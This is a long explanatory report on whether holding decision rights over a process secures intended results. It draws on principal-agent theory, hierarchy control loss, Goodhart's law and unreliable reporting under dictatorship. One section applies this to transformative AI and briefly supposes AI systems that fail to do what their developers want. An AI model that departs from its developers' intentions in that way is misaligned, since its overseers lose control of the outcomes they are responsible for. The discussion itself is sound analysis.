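# Does holding power over a process secure the results its holders want?

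## What it means to hold power over a process

People who want a particular result often begin by trying to control whatever produces it. A political party seeks the health ministry because it wants better hospitals. An investor who thinks a company makes the wrong product buys enough shares to outvote the other owners. Both expect control to bring the result, or at least to make it much more likely. Political scientists, economists and sociologists have long studied how often and how fully that expectation comes true, and the question has become a practical one for people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

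In this report, the *holder* is the person or group with the right to decide, such as an owner, a board, a minister or a founder. The *process* is what the holder decides about, such as an organisation, a project, a policy or the development of a technology. A *decision right* is the recognised right to choose what the process does next.

An imaginary health minister orders the country's hospitals to shorten their waiting lists. The figures in this example are also invented. This report discusses the effects of hospital targets in England alongside the experiments on authority in public services.

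### Dictating what others do and getting what one wants

The minister has power in one sense: hospital managers take instructions from the ministry and can lose their jobs for ignoring them. The political scientist Robert Dahl influentially defined this sense in *The Concept of Power* (1957): A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Dahl imagined standing on a street corner and "commanding" drivers to keep to the right. They would do so anyway, so he has no power over them, whereas a policeman who diverts them into a side street does. By this standard, a minister who orders hospitals to open clinics they had already planned exercises no power.

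Philosophers call this power-over and distinguish it from power-to, the capacity to act or to bring something about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) illustrates power-over with Max Weber's classic definition of power as the probability of carrying out one's own will despite resistance. It illustrates power-to with Thomas Hobbes's definition of power as a person's present means to obtain some future apparent good. Theorists disagree about whether power-over is a kind of power-to or a separate concept. Having power over people need not reduce what they can do. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) borrows the example of a basketball coach who decides the team's training and positions with the players' consent, and whose decisions build their skills and careers.

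Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as achieving what we ourselves want rather than dictating what other things do. They point out that a farmer who cannot cook stays hungry after a great harvest. On their definition, someone is in control if they can set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it comes anyway, and nobody controls a lottery by winning it once. Even if every hospital in the country obeyed the minister, the queues might stay the same, in which case the minister would not control waiting times.

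Queues can also shrink without the ministry's help, for example because a new drug spares thousands of patients an operation. The political theorist Brian Barry called the probability of getting what you want without trying luck, and the extra probability that comes from trying decisiveness. Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, set out this scheme and object to how another theorist, Keith Dowding, used it. Dowding described capitalists as systematically lucky, meaning that the structure of society gives them what they want without their having to act. He added a separate reason why they need not intervene, which is that politicians may be afraid to act against the interests of business. Lukes and Haglund answer that a systematic match between a group's interests and the results cannot be chance alone, and that business constrains politicians merely by going about its affairs. The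 objection applies to the minister too, because managers who expect an order may clear their waiting lists before it arrives. The minister can therefore have influence without giving an order that researchers could study. Such influence is harder to measure, but Barry's question of how much more likely it makes the result still applies.

### Four conditions

For the minister's control to bring shorter waits, four things have to be true.

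1. People carry out the holder's orders. The instruction passes through regional offices and hospital managers before it reaches the surgeons and booking clerks who set the dates. Any of them may delay it, or comply only on paper, for instance by keeping a patient off the official list until a date comes free.
2. The holder knows which orders to give. If the real shortage is of anaesthetists, telling surgeons to operate more achieves little, however willing they are. The minister may never hear of the shortage.
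3. The holder keeps both position and aims. Training anaesthetists takes years, and the minister may be out of office before the first one qualifies. Or the minister stays, spends those years defending the department's figures in parliament, and ends up caring more about the figures than about the patients.
4. The result depends on this process and not mainly on outside forces. A bad influenza winter fills the beds. So does a lack of nursing-home places, over which the health ministry may have no say.

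Some of these failures are much easier to notice than others. Disobedience usually leaves a trace that an inspector could find. When the order itself was wrong, the waits grew even though everyone did as the minister asked, and from the capital this can look like disobedience. A change of aims is perhaps the hardest to see, because the person best placed to report it is the one whose aims have changed.

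Chin and colleagues also list four requirements, but divide them differently. Whoever is in control must be able to set and reset goals, and must run a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. They must have enough capacity to counter whatever disturbs the plan, which the cybernetician Ross Ashby called requisite variety. And the goals of subordinate parts must fit the goals of the whole. Much of this overlaps with the minister's case, because shared goals are one reason people carry out orders, and sensing is a large part of knowing which orders to give. Their list, which applies to anyone or anything that sets goals, does not treat losing office separately. It needs separate treatment here because the question is whether particular people should expect a position to bring the results they want.

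### How the conditions compound

Suppose each condition holds nine times in ten, and that each holds or fails independently of the rest. The chance that all four hold is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.6561,

or about 66%. A holder with excellent odds on every point still falls short about one time in three. At eight in ten apiece the figure is 41%, and at seven in ten it is 24%. For nine chances in ten overall, each condition would have to hold more than 97% of the time.

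This calculation only illustrates how probabilities multiply and does not estimate any real probability. Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky multiplied probabilities in the same way in their book on how American federal programmes fare, and the product was so low that any programme's success looked paradoxical. In *Improbable Implementation*, Alexander (1989) re-examined their model and concluded that the "proof" depended on the model's assumptions and computations, that the probabilities had no empirical basis, and that the model fitted only one special case of how organisations put policy into practice.

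The result depends on the assumption that the four conditions fail independently. If the failures never coincide, each spoils a separate tenth of the cases and all four conditions hold in 60%; if they always coincide, the figure is 90%. A minister with a hostile department could easily face several failures at once, since staff who are slow to carry out orders may also pass on poor information. A second, independent chance at each condition would raise its probability from 90% to 99%, so that all four would hold about 96% of the time, but a dismissed minister seldom gets a second chance. Repeated attempts at the other conditions also cannot raise the overall rate above that of the least likely one. If waits depend mainly on the ministry in only half of cases, all four conditions can hold in at most half.

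The 66% is the chance that everything the minister's plan relies on is in place. Waits may still fall if something is missing, by luck in Barry's sense, so the 66% is not the chance that waits fall.

### Three claims and the replacement holder

People who argue about power tend to confuse three claims. The weakest is that holders make a difference to results, such as how long hospital patients wait. A stronger claim is that holders move results in the direction they intend, and the strongest is that they secure the result they want. A minister whose reorganisation throws hospitals into confusion has made a large difference, but not the intended one.

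Dahl's measure of power helps to distinguish the claims. It is the probability of the result if the holder acts, minus the probability if the holder does not. In one of Dahl's examples, the Senate votes for a tax rise with probability 0.4 if the President appeals for it on television and 0.1 otherwise, so the President's power is 0.3. Zero means no power. Dahl also allows for negative values, where acting makes the result less likely. His example is a son who would have stayed at home on Saturday morning but goes swimming whenever his father asks him to stay and mow the lawn. The maximum is 1, which means that the result always happens if the holder acts and never happens otherwise.

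Dahl also warned that such figures cannot be added up to give a person's total power, because there is no valid way to combine the kind of response, the number of people and the change in probability into a single measure. The minister may have nearly complete power over who runs the hospitals but very little over how long patients wait.

For someone deciding whether to seek an office, the second number in the subtraction is the result under whoever would otherwise hold it, rather than the result if nobody acted, because offices rarely stay empty. If this minister had not taken the post, another politician would have, and that person is the *replacement holder*. LeadershipNow's *Do Leaders Really Matter* (2012) quotes a similar definition from the political scientist Gautam Mukunda, who measures a leader's impact as the difference from what would have happened under the most likely alternative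 leader.

The answer can depend on which comparison is used. Suppose the ministry's order raises the chance of shorter waits from 0.3 to 0.6, and every plausible candidate for minister would have given it. The office then adds 0.3 to the chance of shorter waits, but having this minister rather than another candidate adds nothing. A country deciding whether ministries should have such decision rights should consider the effect of the office, while a politician deciding whether to compete for the job should consider what the rivals would do in it.

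Rivals for a position may be much alike. In Big Think's *Can Leaders Be Measured Like Baseball Players?*, Mukunda says General Electric chose its chief executives from people who had spent more than twenty years at the company. The five finalists had all come through the same long evaluation, and Mukunda thinks it hardly mattered which of them won. In *The paths of glory*, Mukunda calls this selection filtration and argues that leaders who bypass it can differ greatly from the alternatives and vary more widely in how well or badly they perform. That wider variation would support the claim that some holders make a difference, but it would leave open whether they get what they intend.

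Five imaginary ministers, all wanting shorter waits, show how the claims separate once the replacement holder supplies the second number.

| Chance of shorter waits under this minister | Chance under the replacement holder | Difference | What is true of the minister |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | Makes no difference to the chance |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.30 | Makes a difference, in the wrong direction |
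| 0.60 | 0.50 | +0.10 | Moves the result the intended way without securing it |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | +0.45 | Comes close to securing the result |
| 0.95 | 0.94 | +0.01 | Gets the result, and would almost certainly have got it from a rival |

### Why writers on the long-term future ask

Transformative AI means AI that would change society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Many plans for it begin with putting the right people in control of its development. In the Cold Takes post *How to make the best of the most important century?*, Holden Karnofsky calls this the "competition" frame, in which the main issue is which governments, companies or people lead. He contrasts it with a "caution" frame, where the main issue is whether anyone develops the technology too fast or too recklessly. He puts serious weight on both but fears that people will overrate competition, partly because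 they tend to be overconfident about who the good side is. A later Cold Takes post adds that the competition frame is easier to understand.

People who are overconfident about the good side misjudge the replacement holder. The dispute between the frames also depends on whether people or AI systems will carry out the holder's orders. Karnofsky observes that people who think it will be easy to make AI systems do what their developers want often favour competition, because they expect whoever develops advanced AI first to use it effectively. If the systems do not do what their developers want, a well-chosen holder has the same trouble as a minister whose hospitals ignore the ministry. The arguments for and against seeking influence over AI therefore depend heavily on how reliably AI systems will do what their developers want.

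### What each kind of evidence can show

Formal models of delegation describe what a holder can expect when subordinates want something else or know more than the holder does. They show that a failure can happen and what makes it worse, but not how common it is. Social theory about limited knowledge and unintended consequences (results of a deliberate action that the actor did not aim at) also doesn't show how common failure is, and it mostly concerns whether holders know what to order.

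Studies of capture, in which an institution comes to serve those it depends on or oversees instead of its stated purpose, follow real organisations over years. Researchers tend to pick cases where something went wrong, so estimating how often capture happens requires statistical tests across many institutions. Laboratory experiments that assign authority at random are the cleanest way to establish cause, but the stakes are small and the sessions short. Natural experiments on leaders use accidents that change who is in charge, and they come closest to comparing a leader with whoever would otherwise have held power. They are better at detecting that a leader made a difference than at showing that the leader wanted that difference.

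States that controlled atomic weapons or advanced chips faced stakes closer to those of transformative AI, but there are few such cases and nobody can rerun them under another government. AI companies are an even closer match, but their record is much shorter. Researchers can test AI systems many times, and those tests show whether a machine behaves as intended when it is given orders.

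## Formal models of delegation

Someone who holds power over a process rarely does the work personally. Economists study delegation with principal-agent models, in which a *principal* delegates a task and an *agent* carries it out. The *agency loss* is the gap between what the principal would get from a perfectly faithful agent and what the principal gets. Most of these models concern the first of the four conditions, that people carry out the holder's orders.

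Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976) divides the cost of delegating into three parts. *Monitoring* is what the principal spends to watch and steer the agent, including through budget limits, operating rules and pay schemes. *Bonding* is what the agent spends to guarantee good behaviour, as when managers hire independent auditors to vouch for their accounts. *Residual loss* is what the principal still loses because the agent's decisions differ from those that would serve the principal best. A sensible principal stops increasing spending on monitoring once another pound would save less than a pound, so some residual loss remains even in a well-run organisation.

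Jensen and Meckling thought the problem existed in every organisation, including universities, government bureaus and unions, and at every level of management. Managers who answer to the owners also depend on deputies whom they cannot watch completely. Jensen and Meckling analysed only the relationship between a company's owners and its top managers. They expected the other relationships to be harder to analyse, because the obligations are more varied and contracts seldom spell them out.

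### Hidden effort

Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, analysed what happens when the principal sees the result but not the agent's effort. The result depends on effort and luck, and the agent dislikes effort and risk. If the principal could see the effort, a steady wage for doing the agreed work and a penalty for not doing it would solve the problem. Economists call this solution first-best.

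When the principal cannot see the agent's effort, a fixed wage gives the agent no reason to work. Pay has to depend on the result, which is partly luck, so the agent wants compensation for the risk. Holmstrom proved that the best available contract is strictly worse than the first-best outcome, which the principal could get if effort were visible, and that the principal would still like the agent to work harder under that contract. The proof assumes that even a very bad result could have followed from the agreed effort. If some results could only come from slacking, the principal could penalize them heavily enough to get the agreed effort at no extra cost.

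In Holmstrom's example, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine runs, on average, before it breaks down. When effort is visible, the repairman works at level 1 for a flat payment. When it is hidden, the best contract pays more the longer the machine runs, and the repairman works at only half that level. Holmstrom's measure of the welfare of both sides falls from 3/4 to 9/16, a loss of a quarter. The size of the loss depends on the numbers used in the example.

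Better evidence about the work reduces the loss. Suppose the machine can also fail because of a part the repairman does not control. If the principal can tell which part failed, the best contract pays the repairman more when that part was at fault. Holmstrom proved more generally that a signal can make both sides better off exactly when it carries some information about effort that the result alone does not. Even casual supervision provides such information. Figures on influenza admissions would help the minister tell a badly run hospital from an unlucky one. But the theorem does not show how much a signal is worth, and collecting it may cost more than it saves.

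Harris and Raviv (1979) found that monitoring brings no gain when the agent is indifferent to risk. Such an agent could pay the principal a fixed sum and keep everything the work produced, and would then have every reason to work as hard as the task deserved. Few agents can afford to do this. For example, a hospital manager cannot buy a year of the hospital's results from the ministry.

### A bonus for success

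A common version of the model therefore bars the principal from charging the agent. Both sides care only about their average gains and losses. *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* (2020) attributes this version to the economist Sappington, who published it in 1983.

Suppose a task succeeds with probability 0.4 if the agent coasts and 0.8 if the agent works hard, and hard work costs the agent the equivalent of 10. The principal sees only whether the task succeeded, and pays a bonus *b* if it did and nothing if it failed. The agent works hard if

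0.8*b* − 10 ≥ 0.4*b*, so *b* ≥ 25.

An agent who makes the effort earns the bonus of 25 eight times in ten, so the principal pays 20 on average, twice what the effort costs the agent. The principal has to pay this much because an agent who does not make the effort still earns the bonus four times in ten, and the principal cannot take money back after a failure.

| What the principal nets on average | Success worth 100 | Success worth 40 |
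|---|---|---|
| Visible effort, agent paid 10 | 80 − 10 = 70 | 32 − 10 = 22 |
| Hidden effort, bonus of 25 | 80 − 20 = 60 | 32 − 20 = 12 |
| Low effort, no bonus | 40 | 16 |

If success is worth 100, the principal pays the bonus and nets 60. The agent works hard and receives the entire agency loss of 10. If success is worth 40, the principal accepts low effort, because that nets 16 and paying for high effort would net only 12. Yet high effort would have added 16 to the expected value at a cost of 10, so the principal and agent together forgo a gain of 6. The same thing happens whenever success is worth more than 25 but less than 50, because the expected gain from high effort exceeds the cost of the effort but not the expected bonus. The effort is low because the principal chose not to pay for more, though an outsider might blame a lazy agent.

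Jensen and Meckling would class the extra 10 in the first case as monitoring, which in their usage includes pay schemes, and the 6 in the second as residual loss. An inspector who reliably reported the agent's effort would be worth up to 10 to the principal in the first case and up to 6 in the second. Bonding would also work, because an agent who could put down a deposit of 10, and lose it on failure, would work hard for a success payment of 15. The principal would then pay an average of 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 10 = 10, which is what the effort costs.

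Balmaceda, Balseiro and colleagues (2016), in *Bounds on the welfare loss from moral hazard with limited liability*, calculated how large these losses can be. Under some technical conditions, the two sides together get at least 1/*E* of the best possible total, where *E* is the number of effort levels the agent can choose from. With two levels, they get at least half. In the example above, they get two-thirds in the worst case, which occurs when success is worth just under 50. More levels allow larger losses, but a second limit applies. If the hardest work makes the best result ten times as likely as the least work does, the best possible total is at most about 3.3 times what the contract achieves.

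A minister usually has more than one agent and often has to offer them all the same terms. *Anonymous Contracts* (2026) finds that when pay cannot be negative, the worst-case gap between the best possible total and what a uniform contract achieves grows with the number of agents. It grows slowly, roughly logarithmically, unless the agents' chances of success differ enormously.

### Work that nobody measures

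Most jobs involve several tasks, and the principal can usually measure only some of them. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) discussed the American dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills tested. Single-task models could not represent the opponents' worry because the agent in them had no other task to neglect.

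In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an agent divides attention among several tasks and does not mind working up to a point. A builder on a fixed wage will therefore work a normal day and divide it as the customer asks. If the customer adds a bonus for finishing on time, because that is easy to measure and careful workmanship can't be measured, the builder has a reason to favor speed. If attention to the two tasks is interchangeable for the builder, all of the builder's hours will go to finishing on time.

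Suppose the value of a job is the hours spent on workmanship multiplied by the hours spent on speed. A ten-hour day split equally between them is worth 25. With a bonus for speed, the builder may work twelve hours, all of them on speed, and the job is worth nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that when the unmeasured task is essential in this way, the best contract has no bonus, even for a builder who does not mind risk.

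In less extreme cases, where the agent gives some attention to both tasks, the best bonus rate for the measured task is

(*B*₁ − *B*₂ · *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / (1 + *rσ*²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂)).

*B*₁ is the value to the principal of a little more effort on the measured task, and *B*₂ is the corresponding value for the unmeasured task. The *C* terms describe how quickly the agent's burden grows, and the ratio *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ is how much unmeasured effort is displaced by one extra unit of measured effort. The numerator is the value of the work gained minus the value of the work lost. The best bonus is zero when these values are equal and negative when the lost work is worth more. A greater dislike of risk (*r*) or a noisier measure (*σ*²) increases the denominator and brings the bonus closer to zero.

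A minister who gains new ways to reward short waiting lists has more power over hospital managers but may get worse hospitals, even though everyone responds to the rewards exactly as the ministry intended.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also described remedies. An employer can put the easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another, and use strong incentives only in the first. It can also restrict what employees do on the side, which makes neglecting the unmeasured work less tempting. They pointed to fast-food chains, where franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales while managers of otherwise similar company-owned stores typically received no incentive pay. They argued that a franchisee also owns the long-term value of the store and so has a reason to protect it, which a salaried manager with a sales bonus would lack. The pattern fits the theory but does not test it. In *Pay For Performance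 and Beyond* (2016), Holmström described how his work moved over his career from models of performance pay to models in which firms rely heavily on instruments other than money.

### Intentions lost down a hierarchy

In 1967 the economist Oliver Williamson argued that organisations lose part of the leader's intention at every level, even when everyone wants the same thing. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) quotes the argument at length. Williamson drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass a story or drawing along a chain. In one, a drawing of an owl became a recognisable cat after eighteen people had copied it in turn, each working from the previous drawing. Reports going up a hierarchy and orders coming down it pass through similar chains.

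Williamson defined control as the fraction *a* of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies. If the fraction is the same at each handover, an organisation with *n* levels retains *a*ⁿ⁻¹. Suppose 90% of the minister's intention survives each of five handovers on the way to the booking clerk. Then

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59,

so 59% arrives. At 99% per handover the figure is 95%, and at 80% it is 33%. Removing levels does not automatically help, because each manager then has more subordinates and less time for each. A hundred workers need three levels if every boss can handle ten people, and four if every boss can handle only five.

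The 59% depends on the assumption that losses build up and nobody repairs them, as do the multiplied probabilities that Alexander criticised. The economists Marris and Mueller rejected that assumption in 1980, arguing that organisations with effective monitoring could grow indefinitely without losing efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that no copy can be more faithful than its original. That is true of a chain of copies, but a minister who visits the clinic and talks to the clerk replaces the garbled message instead of copying it. Links between people at the same level may also help, according to *Control loss and Fayol's gangplanks*, an analysis of how influence spreads through networks.

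Williamson also assumed the loss at each level without explaining it. *Incentives in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee, 2009) surveys attempts to derive it from the incentives of supervisors and workers. In the best-known attempt, a 1978 model by Calvo and Wellisz, supervisors check subordinates at random and dock the pay of those they catch slacking. The loss disappears because the owner can repeat the same wage and rate of checking at every level, so workers at the bottom of a tall hierarchy try as hard as those in a small firm. If workers know in advance when someone will check, they work only then, and the owner's limited time again restricts the size of the firm.

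Calvo and Wellisz dealt with effort, so their result does not address Bartlett's garbled messages. They also assumed that supervisors report honestly. Mookherjee describes a 1986 model by Jean Tirole in which the worker can bribe the supervisor to hide evidence that the job was easy. The principal responds by rewarding supervisors who disclose such evidence and by weakening the worker's incentives, which leaves less to gain from a bribe. If the supervisor dislikes risk, this reduces both effort and profit.

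Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn go further than Williamson. In their computer simulation, control in any organisation eventually falls so low that the leader no longer has the information to diagnose what is wrong, even if nothing outside it changes. The simulation makes this plausible under its assumptions about communication, but it is weak evidence about how long this would take in a real ministry.

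### Formal and real authority

Holders of power often approve decisions they do not understand. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the organisation's decisions. Shareholders have the right to choose a board, but top executives may dominate the board and may in turn approve whatever the divisions propose. A principal who knows little about the options does well to accept a subordinate's proposal, as long as their interests do not differ too much, because overruling it blindly could easily produce a worse result.

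In Aghion and Tirole's model, principal and agent choose among several projects that look alike until someone investigates. The principal's investigation succeeds with probability *E* and the agent's with probability *e*. The principal's favourite project brings the principal *B*, and the agent's favourite brings the principal *αB* on average, where *α* measures how closely the agent's choice serves the principal. If the principal keeps formal authority, the expected gain is

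*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*,

less the cost of the principal's own investigation. The first term covers the cases in which the principal is informed and chooses. The second covers those in which only the agent is informed, and the principal approves the agent's favourite.

An agent gains from investigating mainly when the principal is uninformed, because an informed principal may overrule the agent's proposal. The agent therefore investigates less when the principal investigates more, so a principal may do better by investigating less than time allows.

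As an invented example, suppose *B* is 100, *α* is 0.8, and the agent's chance of finding out is 0.9 if the principal never investigates and 0.45 if the principal investigates and succeeds half the time. A principal who stays out gets 0.9 × 80 = 72. One who investigates gets 50 + 0.5 × 0.45 × 80 = 68, before subtracting the cost of investigating, so keeping control leaves the principal worse off. If *α* is 0.5 instead, staying out brings 45 and investigating brings about 61 before that cost. The case for keeping control therefore depends on how far the agent's aims differ from the principal's.

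A principal with formal authority finds it hard to promise not to interfere, because interfering is tempting once the agent has done the work. Giving the agent the right to decide makes the promise believable and raises the agent's initiative, but the agent's choice then stands even when the principal knows of a better one. Aghion and Tirole conclude that principals should keep the decisions they already know a great deal about and delegate those that matter more to the agent than to them. In one intermediate arrangement, the agent can act without approval and the principal can step in afterwards, but only with great difficulty, as when a legislature impeaches a president.

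Formal authority can also make its holder less well informed. A subordinate can help the principal investigate, in which case the principal may choose a project the subordinate likes, or keep quiet, in which case the uninformed principal may approve the subordinate's favourite. If their interests differ enough, the subordinate does better by keeping quiet. A minister who insists on deciding everything may therefore hear less from the hospitals and be less likely to meet the second condition, knowing which orders to give.

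### How principals keep losses small

None of these results implies that delegation usually fails. In the bonus example, the principal nets 60 of a possible 70 when success is worth 100, and 780 of a possible 790 when it is worth 1,000. The loss stays at 10 because the same bonus still buys the effort. Principals with much at stake can afford to pay for faithful work, at least where larger stakes do not also give the agent more to gain by cheating. Similarly, *Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard* (2025) finds that, for well-paid agents whose risk aversion is below a certain level, the extra cost of hidden effort shrinks relative to the basic cost of compensating them for the work as their pay elsewhere rises.

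Holmstrom noted that even very rare monitoring is enough if it reveals effort precisely and the principal can impose severe penalties. If the worst penalty is withholding pay, checks must be frequent. In the bonus example, a principal who relied only on checks and caught slackers half the time would have to pay a wage of 20, which is no cheaper than the bonus. Organisations can also divide power over a decision. Fama and Jensen (1983) proposed that large companies, partnerships and nonprofits survive partly because they separate the people who propose and carry out decisions from those who approve and monitor them.

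Competition for better jobs may lead an agent to work hard on a fixed wage, if future employers can see how the last job went. But Jensen and Meckling argued that even in competitive markets, a manager who shares ownership with outside investors runs the firm for less than its full value. Investors still buy the shares because they expect this loss and pay less for them.

Choosing agents who share the principal's aims is perhaps the most powerful remedy. Aghion and Tirole treat *α* as fixed but mention that recruitment, training and career design could raise it. In the example above, replacing an agent whose *α* is 0.5 with one whose *α* is 0.8 increases the hands-off principal's gain from 45 to 72. Loyal agents would also need smaller bonuses and fewer checks, though they would garble messages about as much as anyone else.

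### What the models assume

Most of the models assume that the principal knows a great deal. In the bonus example, the principal knows what effort costs the agent and how much it raises the chance of success. In Holmstrom's model, the principal and agent agree on how likely each result is for a given level of effort. Aghion and Tirole relax this assumption by allowing that the principal may not know which project is best, but someone who investigates can still learn the true payoffs in full. If a minister does not know that the shortage is of anaesthetists, no bonus scheme in these models would reveal it.

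The models also leave out much of politics. Many assume that the principal can commit to a detailed contract and that agents do not collude. Mookherjee explains that if communication and information processing also take no time or resources, a central office can do at least as well as any hierarchy, and the theory cannot explain why managers exist. Principals in the models do not lose office halfway through, and their aims stay the same. The models treat outside forces as luck. In the bonus example, even full effort fails one time in five, and better control over the agent would not change that.

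Agents in these models are mostly self-interested and calculating. Real officials may care about patients, resent close supervision or follow a professional code, and the later experiments on authority offer evidence on how much these motives matter. The models may not describe AI systems, because a developer shapes such a system's aims through training instead of writing it a contract.

The comparison with a replacement holder is also missing. In the bonus example, a rival who also valued success at 100 would offer the same bonus and net the same 60. A rival who valued success at 40 would settle for low effort, and the chance of success would be 0.4 instead of 0.8. Who holds the position can therefore matter a good deal, even with identical agents and powers, because holders differ in what they are willing to pay for.

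## Theories of limited knowledge and unintended consequences

Perfectly faithful subordinates would remove the agency loss, but they would also carry out mistaken orders, such as the minister's order to operate more when there are too few anaesthetists. In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the sociologist Robert K. Merton gave an early and influential account of how actions produce unforeseen results.

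### Merton's sources of unanticipated consequences

Merton's first source of unintended consequences is ignorance. A ministry that moves operations to new clinics cannot know which nurses will refuse to move too. Merton added that gathering facts takes time and energy, so it is often sensible to act without them. Error differs from ignorance because the actor holds a false belief. Merton thought habit was a common cause of error. A minister who once cut waiting times by paying for weekend surgery may try it again in a year when nobody is free to work weekends.

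People may also want the immediate result so much that they ignore later consequences, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". A minister facing an election might clear the queue for surgery by cancelling the training that next year's surgeons need. Basic values can also lead some people to act without regard to consequences. Merton's example was the Protestant ethic of work and thrift, which produced wealth that undermined the ethic's austerity. Finally, a public prediction can change what happens. Marx forecast that workers would grow poorer, and Merton argued that the forecast encouraged them to organise, which slowed the trend.

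Merton stressed that unanticipated results need not be bad. His list of causes is more useful for explaining surprises afterwards than for predicting them, and it applies to shopkeepers as much as to ministers. Friedrich Hayek and James C. Scott gave reasons to expect more ignorance and error at the top of a large organisation than further down.

### What the centre cannot see

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Hayek (1945) argued against the central planning of whole economies, but much of his argument also applies to a single ministry. He pointed out that a great deal of useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place, such as which machine stands idle or which cargo ship is about to sail half empty. Nobody has all of this knowledge, and it changes daily. Statistics do not solve the problem, because compiling them means lumping together items that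 differ in location and quality, and the right decision may depend on those differences. Hayek concluded that a planner must find some way to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

Someone with local knowledge may know little about the rest of the economy. Hayek argued that prices solve this problem. If a source of tin disappears, its price rises, and thousands of users use less of it without needing to know why. When public hospitals charge patients nothing, a booking clerk has no such signal that another hospital needs the operating theatre more. A ministry that leaves decisions to the hospitals therefore loses some coordination, but it would lose local knowledge by making the decisions itself.

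Hayek did not measure how much a centre loses in this way. He also conceded that a body of well-chosen experts may be best placed to draw on what is known in science, although someone then has to choose them.

Scott, a political scientist, studied states that tried to get rid of local differences instead of learning about them. *Seeing Like a State* (1998) begins with foresters in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony, who replaced mixed woodland with straight rows of one species, mostly Norway spruce, so that officials could calculate the amount of timber from a table. The first generation of trees grew very well. The second did much worse, with losses of 20–30% in places, because the plan excluded the undergrowth, insects and dead wood that kept the soil fertile. The damage took about a century to become clear, too late to correct the people who had ordered the planting.

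Scott thought the worst planning disasters combined administrative simplification with great confidence in scientific design, a state able to impose its plans by force, and a society too weak to resist. In his account, obedience helps cause these disasters, because resistance would have warned the planners or forced them to compromise. Scott mostly chose plans that ended badly, so we cannot tell from his book how often large plans fail.

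### Targets that stop tracking the goal

Officials who cannot observe the result they want usually track a number instead. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government uses it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, distinguishes four ways in which a measure can diverge from the goal it stands for.

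- Regressional: the measure is partly luck, so choosing the highest scores also selects for luck. If quality and luck vary equally and independently, and both follow a bell curve, a hospital that scores 10 points above average is on average only 5 points better.
- Extremal: the measure tracks the goal over the usual range but not beyond it. Cutting waits from a year to a month helps patients. Cutting them to a day may require surgeons to operate on people who would have recovered on their own.
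- Causal: the measure and the goal have a common cause, so changing the measure does nothing for the goal. Well-run hospitals may have modern booking software, but installing it in a badly run hospital will not make the hospital well run.
- Adversarial: people with aims of their own manipulate the measure, as some English hospitals did when they had to meet waiting-time targets.

Only the adversarial variant needs a subordinate who wants something different from the minister. The others can keep a minister from getting the intended result even when staff are completely loyal, and paying people for their results, the usual remedy for hidden effort, does not prevent them. A more powerful minister is also more exposed to the extremal variant, because a weak one could not have pushed waits down to a day.

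### Why power can worsen information

In *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998), the economist Ronald Wintrobe described a further problem, which he called the dictator's dilemma. A dictator needs to know who is loyal, but people who fear the dictator profess loyalty whether they feel it or not. The more they fear the dictator, the less the dictator can learn from what they profess.

The same reasoning applies to news about harvests or waiting lists. Suppose that one harvest in five is bad. If provincial officials always tell the truth, a report of a good harvest settles the matter. If they are so afraid that they admit only one bad harvest in ten, the chance that the harvest was bad despite a good report is

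(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.18.

The ruler would have guessed 20% without any report. Rulers can send inspectors or let newspapers print bad news, but inspectors can be frightened too, and a free press may itself threaten the ruler.

The Soviet state executed the civil servants in charge of the 1937 census because its findings were unsatisfactory, which gave other officials a very clear warning (Becker Friedman Institute, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*). In the paper of the same title, Martinez (2022) tests whether autocracies still produce less reliable figures by comparing official growth with the light that satellites record at night. Lights become brighter as an economy grows, and a statistical office cannot easily fake them. The data cover 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 and include an index of political freedom to separate democracies from autocracies.

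Martinez found that the same increase in night-time light went with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies, after allowing for differences in economic structure and level of development. His main estimate is that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so true growth of 2% is reported as 2.7%. Over twenty years, an economy that had grown by 49% would appear to have grown by 70%. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez 2017), an earlier draft, gave a lower range, with growth inflated by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in the most authoritarian regimes. The gap was wider when governments had more reason to exaggerate, such as in years of low growth and before elections.

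Night lights are only a rough guide to economic growth. Henderson, Storeygard and Weil (2012), in *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space*, found that for countries with poor national accounts, the best estimate gives roughly equal weight to the lights and the official figure. This imprecision matters less when averaging over many countries than when judging one. Democracies are not a fully honest baseline either. Ho Fai Chan and colleagues used the same kind of data on democracies and found that overstated growth tends to precede a rise in support for the government. If democracies exaggerate too, autocracies overstate their growth by more than Martinez's comparison suggests.

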